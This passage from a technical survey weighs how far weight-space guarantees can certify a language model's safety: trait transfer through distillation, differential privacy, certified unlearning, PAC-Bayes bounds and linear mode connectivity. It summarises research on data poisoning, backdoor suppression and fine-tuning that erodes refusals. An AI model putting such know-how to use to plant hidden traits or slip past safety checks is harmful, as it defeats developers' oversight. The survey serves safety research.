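The theorem also requires the teacher's displacement to be small. Zhang and Chen tested larger displacements by training digit teachers with increasingly high learning rates. The students' accuracy first rose, because the teachers had learned more, and then fell as the teachers moved far from the shared starting weights. Their explanation is that the starting Jacobian no longer describes the difference between the models, and many different weight changes can reproduce the same auxiliary outputs. A student can then match those outputs perfectly while its weights move in directions unrelated to digits.

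They also tested how much of the teacher's change has to be visible in the outputs the student copies. Their teachers learned to classify both digits and clothing, and then to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started as copies of the models from before they learned this confusion, and were trained to copy only the digit outputs on digit images. Zhang and Chen predicted the result with a measure, χ, which is the share of the trait-relevant part of d that a student could reconstruct from the copied outputs. χ is zero in the two-weight example where the trait depends only on the second weight.

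| Network | χ | Student's confusion as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | About 0 | About 0 |
| Small fully connected | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The measure ranked the networks correctly but underestimated transfer in the small fully connected network by almost a factor of four. Calculating it requires the altered teacher's weights and a definition of the hidden trait, which a developer worried about an unknown trait would not have.

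### Explaining without predicting

The theorem explains how training on unrelated data can transfer a trait, because it identifies a push toward the teacher that does not depend on what the data mean. Predicting whether a particular student will acquire a particular trait also requires knowing how large the push is, how the trait depends on the weights, and how the optimizer changes the push over thousands of steps, none of which the theorem provides. The most useful predictors in these studies, steering strength and χ, come from measurements on particular models.

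A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to certify a student as safe. The theorem doesn't apply when the teacher and student have different starting weights. Choosing such a teacher probably reduces the risk, but Tang and colleagues' results show that a trait can still pass to the student. When the theorem does apply, it guarantees a step toward the teacher, which is a reason to test the student for the teacher's known faults even when the training data look clean.

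## Guarantees about the distribution of trained models

Two training runs on the same data usually end at different weights, because the examples come in a different order or the method adds noise on purpose. The guarantees in this section describe how likely a training procedure is to produce models of a given kind, or how well such models do on average. Some hold even for behavior that nobody has tested.

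### Differential privacy as a limit on behavior

Researchers developed differential privacy to keep models from revealing individual training records. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of weight settings,

P(weights in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(weights in S, without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, which hides the effect of any single example.

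This guarantee carries over from weights to behavior. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, no later computation on a private result can weaken its privacy, provided the computation doesn't use the private data again. A model's behavior depends on the data only through the weights, so for any behavior B,

P(B with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(B without it) + δ.

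B could be "complies with most bomb-making requests in Welsh" or "has some prompt that makes it reveal a password". Nobody has to test for B or think of it, so this guarantee does not need to assume that outputs on test inputs settle whether a model has a disposition.

With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If one in 1,000 training runs without the record produces a model with a dangerous behavior, the probability with the record is at most about 0.0027 plus δ. The limit also applies to the loss of good behavior. If 99% of runs without the record produce a model that refuses a certain request, at least about 97.3% minus δ of runs with the record do too.

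However, the guarantee only compares two training runs and does not establish that either produces a good model. If 90% of runs without the record produce a model that helps with bomb-making, 90% of runs with the record may do so too, even when the procedure is private. A procedure that ignores its data and picks random weights is perfectly private, with ε = 0.

The protection also weakens quickly for groups of records. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule that k records together have a guarantee of (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). For 100 records at ε = 0.1, the factor e^(kε) is e^10, or about 22,000. The upper limit for a behavior with a probability of 0.001 is then 22, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Only behaviors rarer than about one in 22,000 get any protection.

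Groups of this size matter because fine-tuning on just 100 math problems damaged Qwen's refusals in experiments by Springer and colleagues. To know whether fine-tuning as a whole preserved safety, a developer has to treat the entire fine-tuning set as the group. With 1,000 records at ε = 0.1, the factor is e^100.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data, so adding clean data does little to help. In *Amulet* (2025), DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor in a language model while there were few poisoned records, but its protection faded as their number grew. (The earlier bounds on reachable weights also cover poisoned data, but they limit every possible outcome instead of its probability.)

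### Privacy in a billion-weight model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the time it was the largest such model with public weights. At ε = 2, a single record can raise the probability of a training outcome from 0.001 to at most about 0.0074.

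A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), so a long document fills several records. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a document that fills seven records in total, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million.

Actual protection may be much better than this worst case. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples. They detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model without private training detectably memorized some of its training data.

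Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B, and 11.2% on trivia, compared with 39.8%. Sinha and colleagues say its usefulness is comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less factual than Gemma 3 1B, with average scores of 43.2% and 51.9% on AI topics. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

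### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same inequality after training. Suppose a developer has to delete certain records, called the forget set, from a finished model. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if the models it produces are nearly indistinguishable, in the sense above, from those of a reference procedure that never used the forget set. For any behavior B, the probability that an unlearned model shows B is at most e^ε times the probability under the reference procedure, plus δ.

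Private training provides this guarantee automatically, but the noise has to be large enough to hide the whole forget set. Koloskova and colleagues add noise only after the deletion request arrives. In one version of their method, they first shrink the weight vector if its length exceeds a limit. They then fine-tune on the remaining data, adding noise at every step, until the guarantee holds. Each noisy step makes it harder to tell whether the starting model was trained on the forget set. Finally, they train the model without added noise to recover lost performance.

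They tested this at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with a forget set of 10% of the data. On a set of object photographs, their method brought a network with 20,000 weights to 50% accuracy in 23 passes through the data, while retraining from scratch took 30 passes. In another experiment, they trained only a small network on top of a frozen image model. Their method reached 60% accuracy on a 100-class task, while private training never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

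Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method will be difficult to scale up. In one run on a model with 20,000 weights, the noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise vector therefore had a length of about 35, while the shrunken model's weight vector had a length of at most 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero before ordinary training restored it. In the basin experiments, a noise level of 0.006 was enough to eliminate Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability, so noise of 0.25 would presumably destroy such a model. Many other certified methods require a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and *SoK* (2026) notes that modern deep networks don't have one.

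Many unlearning methods have no certificate. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested methods with and without one. They repeatedly trained a model on a random half of some candidate batches, unlearned that half, and tried to guess from the resulting model which batches had been used. Guessing much better than chance shows that ε must be above a certain value, so the audit can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm it. For certified methods this value was very small. For methods without a proof, such as training the model to do badly on the forget set, it often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee with an ε that large would be useless.

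Even a perfect certificate covers only the influence of the deleted records. If a developer deletes 100 documents about a pathogen but keeps textbooks that contain the same facts, the reference model also learns those facts. Methods that try to remove a whole ability usually lack a certificate, and further training can restore the ability.

### Why weights alone cannot prove deletion

Some researchers count unlearning as successful if the model's weights end up close to those of a model trained without the deleted data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that different data can lead to the same weights.

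Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is half the squared difference between w and a label y. The gradient is w − y. A batch with labels 1 and 3 has the same average gradient, w − 2, as a batch with labels 2 and 2, so both produce the same training step. If someone asks the developer to delete the record with label 3, the developer could leave the model unchanged and present a training log that lists the second batch. The same weights would then count both as trained on the record and as never trained on it.

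Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that it gets easier with larger batches, whose average gradients differ less from one another. They also tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. To replace a batch of 1,000 images that included the image to be deleted, they drew many random batches without it and kept the batch whose training step matched best. The resulting weights were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the originals.

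In practice, a verifier may still be able to detect such forgeries. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights vary when someone honestly recomputes a training step, since rounding can differ between computers. Existing forgeries had errors often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation. Exact forgeries may exist, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one made of valid images and labels is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that only a tiny fraction of all possible data points would give nearly the same training step as a given data point.

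These replies make it harder to pass off a forged log, but a verifier needs the log to use them, including the weights at each step. Someone who has only the final weights cannot establish that the developer deleted a record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure. This applies to certified unlearning too, because its certificate holds only if the developer ran the certified algorithm. The final weights can still provide evidence against a claim of deletion, for instance if the model reproduces a long passage from the record.

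The identical-weights argument matters less for safety than for privacy law. Two models with the same weights behave the same way under the same conditions, whatever data produced them. Forging therefore casts doubt on claims about a model's training history but not about its behavior.

### PAC-Bayes and weight distance

Differential privacy and certified unlearning both compare a model with another one. PAC-Bayes bounds instead limit a model's average loss on new examples. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a distribution P over weights before seeing the training examples, and afterward a second distribution Q, which may depend on them. For a loss between 0 and 1, one version of the bound, from *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), is

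R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / (2n)].

R̂(Q) is the average loss on the n training examples for weights drawn from Q, and R(Q) is the average loss on new examples from the same source. δ is the probability that the bound fails.

Weight distance enters through the choice of P and Q. Let P be the original weights θ₀ plus normal noise of level σ, and let Q be the fine-tuned weights θ plus the same kind of noise. Then, as *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) states,

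KL(Q‖P) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ²).

Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 1 and σ is 0.01, so the divergence is 5,000. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm adds 14.5, and the gap is √(5,014.5/200,000), or about 0.16. If the noisy model fails on 2% of the training examples, it should fail on at most about 18% of new ones. Staying close to the original weights helps because it limits how closely training can fit the quirks of its examples.

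The gap depends heavily on both distance and noise:

| Distance | Noise level σ | KL divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 500,000 | 1.58 (empty) |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 31,250 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 500,000 | 1.58 (empty) |

More noise gives a smaller gap, but the bound applies to the noisy model, so the noise must be small enough for that model to keep working. Qwen2.5-7B would not work at σ = 0.01, but its safety score held up at σ = 0.001. At that noise level, the gentlest Alpaca fine-tuning in the earlier table of update lengths (length 0.25) would have a gap of 0.40 even with 100,000 examples.

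A developer who can collect fresh test examples needs only about 60 of them to get the same gap of 0.16 at 95% confidence, by the Hoeffding margin from the first section, with no noise and no limit on distance. PAC-Bayes, however, needs no held-out data and holds for every Q at once, so a developer can choose the model after looking at the training results. It is also more useful than a test set for explaining why training generalizes.

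### Current bounds for language models

For years, most bounds for large networks were vacuous: they guaranteed nothing better than guessing. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the first non-vacuous bounds for language models covered only compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The paper extended such bounds to compressed models with up to 70 billion weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original.

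These bounds replace weight distance with the number of bits needed to describe the model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter description than earlier methods produced. A student model generates candidate training examples, and a teacher model picks which ones the student trains on. The starting model and the list of picks are enough to rebuild the trained student exactly, so the list serves as its description. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the list takes roughly one bit per weight.

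Their bound applies to the student, not to the teacher. Its main term is the description length in nats, divided by the number of training tokens and multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With one bit per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is about 0.37 nats per token. With four bits per weight, as in the previous best bounds, it would be 1.5. Further terms add to both figures. Qiu and colleagues also found that the bound gets tighter as models grow, which bounds based on a fixed number of bits per weight failed to capture.

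In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B models on math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, then trained a student to imitate it using far fewer adjustable numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. Using ordinary LoRA directly gave only vacuous bounds, because its updates took too many bits to describe.

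These are strong results for average accuracy on tasks like those in training. Zhu and colleagues note that the bounds no longer hold if the model is deployed on a different mix of tasks, unless someone collects labeled examples of the new mix.

### One bad input in a million

Suppose a model answers perfectly except on one prompt in a million, where it gives instructions for a weapon. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, its average loss is 0.000001. A guarantee that the average loss is below 0.01 holds for this model, but it would also hold for one that failed on 9,000 prompts in a million. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues are even looser. They allow true accuracy to be 6 to 11 percentage points below measured accuracy, which is 60,000 to 110,000 extra failures per million tasks.

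The gap in the PAC-Bayes formula above shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 17 trillion examples, even if training had not moved the weights at all. Bounds designed for rare failures need fewer examples. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 refusals in the first section, three million fresh prompts without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in a million, but an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure could still send it every time.

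Rare failures are even harder to detect in averages over tokens. If the safe token becomes 22,000 times less likely in one position out of a million, the average log loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, far less than the 0.37 nats in the example above. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that such bounds may not capture other properties of a model, such as bias.

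Differential privacy does cover the rare prompt, because B can be "gives weapon instructions in response to this prompt". But it limits only how much a training record can change the probability of that behavior, so a developer still has to find out how likely the behavior was without the record.

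## Linear mode connectivity and shared mechanisms

The guarantees so far have concerned a single model or its training procedure. Researchers can also compare two trained models by measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the loss stays low, some take this as a sign that the two models solve the task in the same way. A developer would then have a reason to expect both to behave similarly on untested inputs.

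### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be two models with the same architecture, and let θ_t = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B be the point a fraction t of the way from A to B. The loss barrier between them is

B = max over t from 0 to 1 of [L(θ_t) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)].

The subtracted terms interpolate linearly between the two models' losses. If those losses are 2.0 and 2.2 and the loss peaks at 2.6 halfway between the models, the barrier is 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5. Theus and colleagues call two models linearly mode connected if their losses are similar and the barrier is approximately zero.

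A barrier can separate two copies of the same function. Take the network

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x),

with (w₁, a₁) = (1, 1) and (w₂, a₂) = (−1, −1). It computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two neurons changes none of its outputs. But halfway between the original and the swapped setting, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. If the correct output is x, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. Undoing the swap reduces the distance between the two settings from 4 to 0, and the barrier disappears.

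Curved paths don't avoid the loss barrier in this network. As w₁ moves from 1 to −1, it must pass through 0, where only the second neuron can respond. That neuron responds either to positive inputs or to negative ones, so the loss is at least 0.25. Adding a third, unused neuron removes the barrier. The third neuron can gradually replace the first, with one outgoing weight rising as the other falls. The first neuron then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weight can move to −1 and it can replace the second neuron in the same way. Finally, the second neuron replaces the third. The output equals x at every point on this path.

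### From curved paths to straight ones

Researchers found curved low-loss paths between trained models before they found straight ones. In 2018, two groups showed that such paths connect image classifiers trained from different starting weights, as Yao, Zhang and Tian recount in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Garipov and colleagues used simple curves, such as chains of straight segments. Draxler and colleagues started with a straight line between the models and repeatedly bent it toward lower loss. These results cast doubt on the idea that trained models sit in isolated basins.

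Models must have more in common for a straight low-loss path to connect them. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. If they made the copies after an early unstable phase, a straight low-loss path connected the finished models. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that such a path would connect even separately trained networks if the neurons of one were reordered to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical matching algorithms and, for some image classifiers, entirely removed the rise in loss along the straight path. According to the summary in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries.

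Reordering alone is not enough to match two transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads a running list of numbers and adds its results to that list. In many models, rotating the list and adjusting every layer to compensate leaves all outputs unchanged. Theus and colleagues therefore searched over rotations as well as reorderings. They first matched the two models' weights as closely as possible, then adjusted the match by gradient descent to lower the loss of models whose weights lie between the two.

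Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both models instead of one and used much larger language models. The table gives loss barriers from the two studies.

| Models | No alignment | Matching weights only | Also lowering the loss in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 10 classes (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
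| Small GPT-2 models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 6.28 nats multiplies a language model's perplexity by about 530, while one of 0.18 nats multiplies it by about 1.2. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, initialization and optimization as well as size.

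The large drop between the last two columns means that a barrier left after alignment is hard to interpret, because a better method might remove it. With weight matching alone, the two Pythia-1B models would have looked completely disconnected. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models allows nothing that transforming one does not, so any advantage of their two-sided method comes from an easier search.

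Yao and colleagues extended earlier work on curved paths to a pair of image generators and a pair of models that match pictures with captions. Starting from one model in each pair, they moved a few layers at a time toward the other, rescaled the weights, and retrained until the loss was low again. The path ended close to the second model, but some layers did not match it exactly. Because the method retrains the model at every step, it shows that a low-loss path exists but gives no reason to think the models along it work alike.

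### How a single weight can separate two training runs

Two runs can end up on opposite sides of a barrier even when their starting weights are almost identical. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a small image classifier, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

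Reordering neurons did not reduce these barriers, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that the two copies had probably learned different functions. Copies separated by higher barriers also had less similar internal signals. This evidence is suggestive, but they used only the simpler matching methods and acknowledge that better ones might have lowered the barriers. They also note that even copies without a barrier had somewhat different internal signals, probably because connected networks can still differ on individual examples.

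Fine-tuning is usually more stable because it starts from trained weights, but longer pretraining does not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from three stages of its pretraining, the fully pretrained version gave the largest barriers on two of five tasks. They saw a similar effect when they trained OLMo on math problems.

They also found that, among image classifiers trained from scratch, models that ended farther apart in straight-line distance had higher barriers between them. Among fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier height had little or no relationship, so a developer cannot infer from a short distance that there is no barrier.

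### Text classifiers with different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether barriers correspond to differences in how models handle unfamiliar inputs. They compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, for most of the models, the starting weights of the final layer. The copies learned one of three tasks, and each task had a diagnostic set on which common shortcuts fail:

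- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The diagnostic set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share all their words although the second doesn't follow from the first.
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words.
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. The diagnostic set takes its sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not use.

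Juneja and colleagues used the convexity gap instead of the ordinary barrier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. Suppose the loss along a line is 0.5 at the start, 0.3 a quarter of the way, 0.5 in the middle, 0.3 at three-quarters and 0.5 at the end. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, its value at both ends. But the loss rises by 0.2 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

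They calculated this gap for every pair of models, using only the loss on ordinary test examples, and grouped models with small gaps between them. The table shows the average scores of the two groups on each task. The maximum score for QQP and CoLA is 1.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, pairs with shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |
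| QQP, ordinary examples | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary examples | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the two groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples, but the larger group did three times as well on the HANS pairs. Sharpness predicted these differences poorly, as it did for the BERT copies in the earlier section on flatness. Juneja and colleagues got similar groups using only the training loss. Most models stayed in their group as training continued, so a developer might be able to tell early which shortcut a model will use.

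Models in the larger group still got about 70% of the HANS pairs wrong. They also did worse than the smaller group on another part of HANS, where the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first. For example, "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not imply "The judge slept". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group relies on grammatical structure and the smaller one mainly on which words appear. Both groups use shortcuts, so connectivity to a known model is useful only if that model's shortcuts are harmless.

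The other tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the two groups differed little on the diagnostic set, and the gaps followed ordinary accuracy more closely than diagnostic accuracy. On CoLA, the smaller group was a single model out of 48. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a model like BERT but with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. Straight-line distance also sorted the BERT models well on MNLI and QQP, although Kwok and colleagues found little relationship between distance and barriers in their BERT experiments. The two studies produced their pairs of models differently, which may explain the disagreement.

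### A definition of shared mechanisms

To say that two models share a mechanism, one needs a definition of mechanism. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define it through controlled changes to the input. They treat each input as the product of separate attributes, such as the shape of an object and its background. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same. If I(θ) is the set of interventions to which model θ is invariant, two models are mechanistically similar when

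I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

For example, a model that recognizes cows by their shape is invariant to changes in the background, while one that recognizes them by the grass behind them is not. The two models are dissimilar even if both are perfectly accurate on photographs of cows in fields.

Mechanistically dissimilar models can still be connected by a curved path. Lubana and colleagues derive this from earlier theorems showing that, in networks with enough spare neurons, all weight settings with zero loss on a dataset form one connected set. One of these theorems requires only one more neuron per layer than the minimum needed to fit the data. Its proof does not depend on what the data contain, so the theorem also covers models that rely on different attributes.

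Lubana and colleagues then looked for low-loss paths between image classifiers. They trained some models on images with an added box whose position revealed the correct answer, and these models learned to use the cue. They trained others on images without the box. They found simple curved paths of low loss between the two kinds of model, but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. Loss stayed low along the curved paths only on the data used to find them. When the researchers moved the boxes at random or replaced the underlying pictures, models at different points on the same path responded differently.

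Juneja and colleagues report something similar for BERT. They used a curved path to connect two models, one of which relied less on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along the path, but loss on HANS rose to peaks. A path with low loss on one dataset can therefore pass through models that do badly on another.

### A conjecture about barriers

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They say they verify this for a network with one hidden layer, but the theorem in their appendix goes in the opposite direction: if two models rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can connect them linearly. They first show that the loss can stay at zero along the line only if matching neurons in the two models switch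 on for the same examples. They then argue that attributes of different complexity require different patterns of switching.

The evidence for the conjecture is therefore mostly experimental. Lubana and colleagues trained models on images with cues, then fine-tuned them on images without cues. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate produced a barrier between the original and the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model no longer relied on the cue. Lower learning rates usually produced no barrier, and the model kept using the cue.

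They also created barriers on purpose with connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the usual loss. One raises the loss on the line back to the original model, and the other makes the model's internal signals for each class similar with and without the cue. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for a model whose original training data had the cue in 70% of images. In the last column, the cue matches the label but the picture does not, so high accuracy means that the model follows the cue.

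| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Wrong picture, correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Both extra terms | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| Without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Without the similarity term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still relied heavily on the cue, although the clean images never contained it. Forcing a barrier nearly eliminated this reliance, even without the similarity term. This is better evidence for the conjecture than a correlation, because the researchers changed the barrier and then observed the mechanism change. But a barrier doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. In another dataset, where each picture came with a second picture as its cue, a model trained without the similarity term scored 74.6%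 with no cue but only 28.2% with the correct cue, because it had learned to answer against the cue.

### The argument for shared behavior, premise by premise

Suppose model A refuses harmful requests, model B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and there is no barrier between them on some dataset D. The argument that B will behave like A outside D has three premises.

- Premise 1: there is no loss barrier between A and B on D.
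- Premise 2: models with no barrier between them on D rely on the same mechanisms.
- Premise 3: models that rely on the same mechanisms behave alike on inputs outside D.
- Conclusion: B behaves like A on inputs outside D.

Premise 1 rests on a measurement that is usually rough. Juneja and colleagues, for instance, measured the loss at intervals of one-tenth of the path, on 512 examples. This would miss a narrow peak between two of these points, or a large rise in loss on a handful of examples.

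Premise 2 does not follow from the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues. They conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, or equivalently that models with the same mechanisms have no barrier. Premise 2 is the converse. Lubana and colleagues say that their claims do not rule out connected models with different mechanisms, and they give linear models as an example. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the shape of an object and x₂ its background. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example and the correct output is x₁, then the weights (1, 0), which use only the shape, and (0, 1), which use only the background, both have zero loss. Every point on the line between them also has zero loss, because the weights always add up to 1, so there is no barrier between the two models.

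They reply that such pairs rarely arise in practice, because ordinary training would make a model use both attributes when they are equally simple. In the example, gradient descent from zero would end at (½, ½). Their theorem also gives Premise 2 some support. It implies that linearly connected models cannot rely on attributes of different complexity, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and datasets in which both attributes predict the answer.

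This reply is less convincing for fine-tuned language models. If fine-tuning stays in the lazy regime described earlier, a model's logits change almost linearly with its weights. The usual loss, −log p, is convex in the logits, so interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned copies cannot raise the loss above the line joining their losses. There is then no barrier between them, whatever each has learned. The absence of a barrier can be informative only when fine-tuning leaves this regime.

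The basin experiments described earlier include an example much more relevant to safety, in which refusals dropped sharply along a fine-tuning direction while other abilities remained. A straight line in weight space can therefore connect a model that refuses to one that complies, even if general abilities remain intact along it.

Premise 3 depends on which interventions the definition includes. If it includes only shape and background, two models that count as similar may still respond differently to color. The definition also depends only on whether the loss changes, not on how much. Suppose changing the background lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 85% and another's from 95% to 20%. Neither is invariant to the background, so they count as similar in this respect.

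### Why the dataset matters

The toy model from the first section, with weights w and v, shows that a barrier on D can imply little about other inputs. Let A be the version with v = 0 and B the version with v = −0.6. Because v has no effect on the prompts in D, all the models on the line between A and B give identical outputs there, and the barrier is zero. On the untested prompts where v matters, the refusal rate falls from 99% at A to 83% halfway and 20% at B.

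Measuring the barrier on the untested prompts would not expose the problem either, because that barrier is also zero. The loss for refusing on these prompts rises from 0.01 at A to 0.18 halfway and 1.62 at B, never going above the straight line between the losses at A and B. The gap between the two models' losses does reveal the difference, but measuring it requires testing B on these prompts.

A barrier measured on one dataset does not by itself imply anything about behavior on other inputs. The BERT results show that the two can still be correlated, presumably because the same weights handle ordinary sentence pairs and the HANS pairs. A developer who wanted to rely on such a correlation would have to establish it for the relevant kind of model and input. Alignment by learned matching adds a complication because it chooses rotations to lower the loss on particular data, so the resulting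 path may have low loss on that data and high loss elsewhere.

A barrier may be more useful as a warning. Under the conjecture, a barrier between a model and its fine-tuned copy suggests that the model's mechanisms have changed, which is a reason to test it again. The neuron-swap example shows that this warning can be false, but fine-tuning rarely reorders neurons. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align their BERT copies, the best match they found left every neuron in place.

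### Missing tests on refusals

A brief search found no study that directly tests whether linear connectivity between language models predicts shared safety behavior. The basin experiments come fairly close, since they scored refusals along lines defined by fine-tuning, but they did not test whether models without a barrier between them also respond with similar refusals to new kinds of prompts.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied whole weight matrices from safety-trained models into versions without that training. The hybrids lie between the two models in that every weight comes from one or the other, but they are not on the straight line between them, where every weight moves by the same fraction. Copying the feed-forward layers restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal behavior as copying the attention layers in every test with malicious prompts. The effect of copying several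 blocks of layers together was not the sum of their separate effects, and copying more blocks did not always increase refusals. If refusals depend on such interactions, they could also rise and fall along a straight line between two models that both refuse.

To test whether loss barriers predict differences in refusals, researchers could fine-tune many copies of one chat model with different random seeds and group the copies by the barriers between them on ordinary training data, as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. The researchers would then compare refusals within and between groups on prompts unlike those in training, such as requests in other languages. If the groups refused differently on these prompts but scored the same on standard safety tests, barriers would give a developer information that those tests miss.

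## Interpolating between models and adding weight differences

Besides measuring the loss along the line between two models, developers make and use new models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, or by adding the weight changes from one training run to the weights from another. This takes almost no computation, so a developer can produce dozens of new models in an afternoon and may have safety tests only for the originals.

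### Model soups and task vectors

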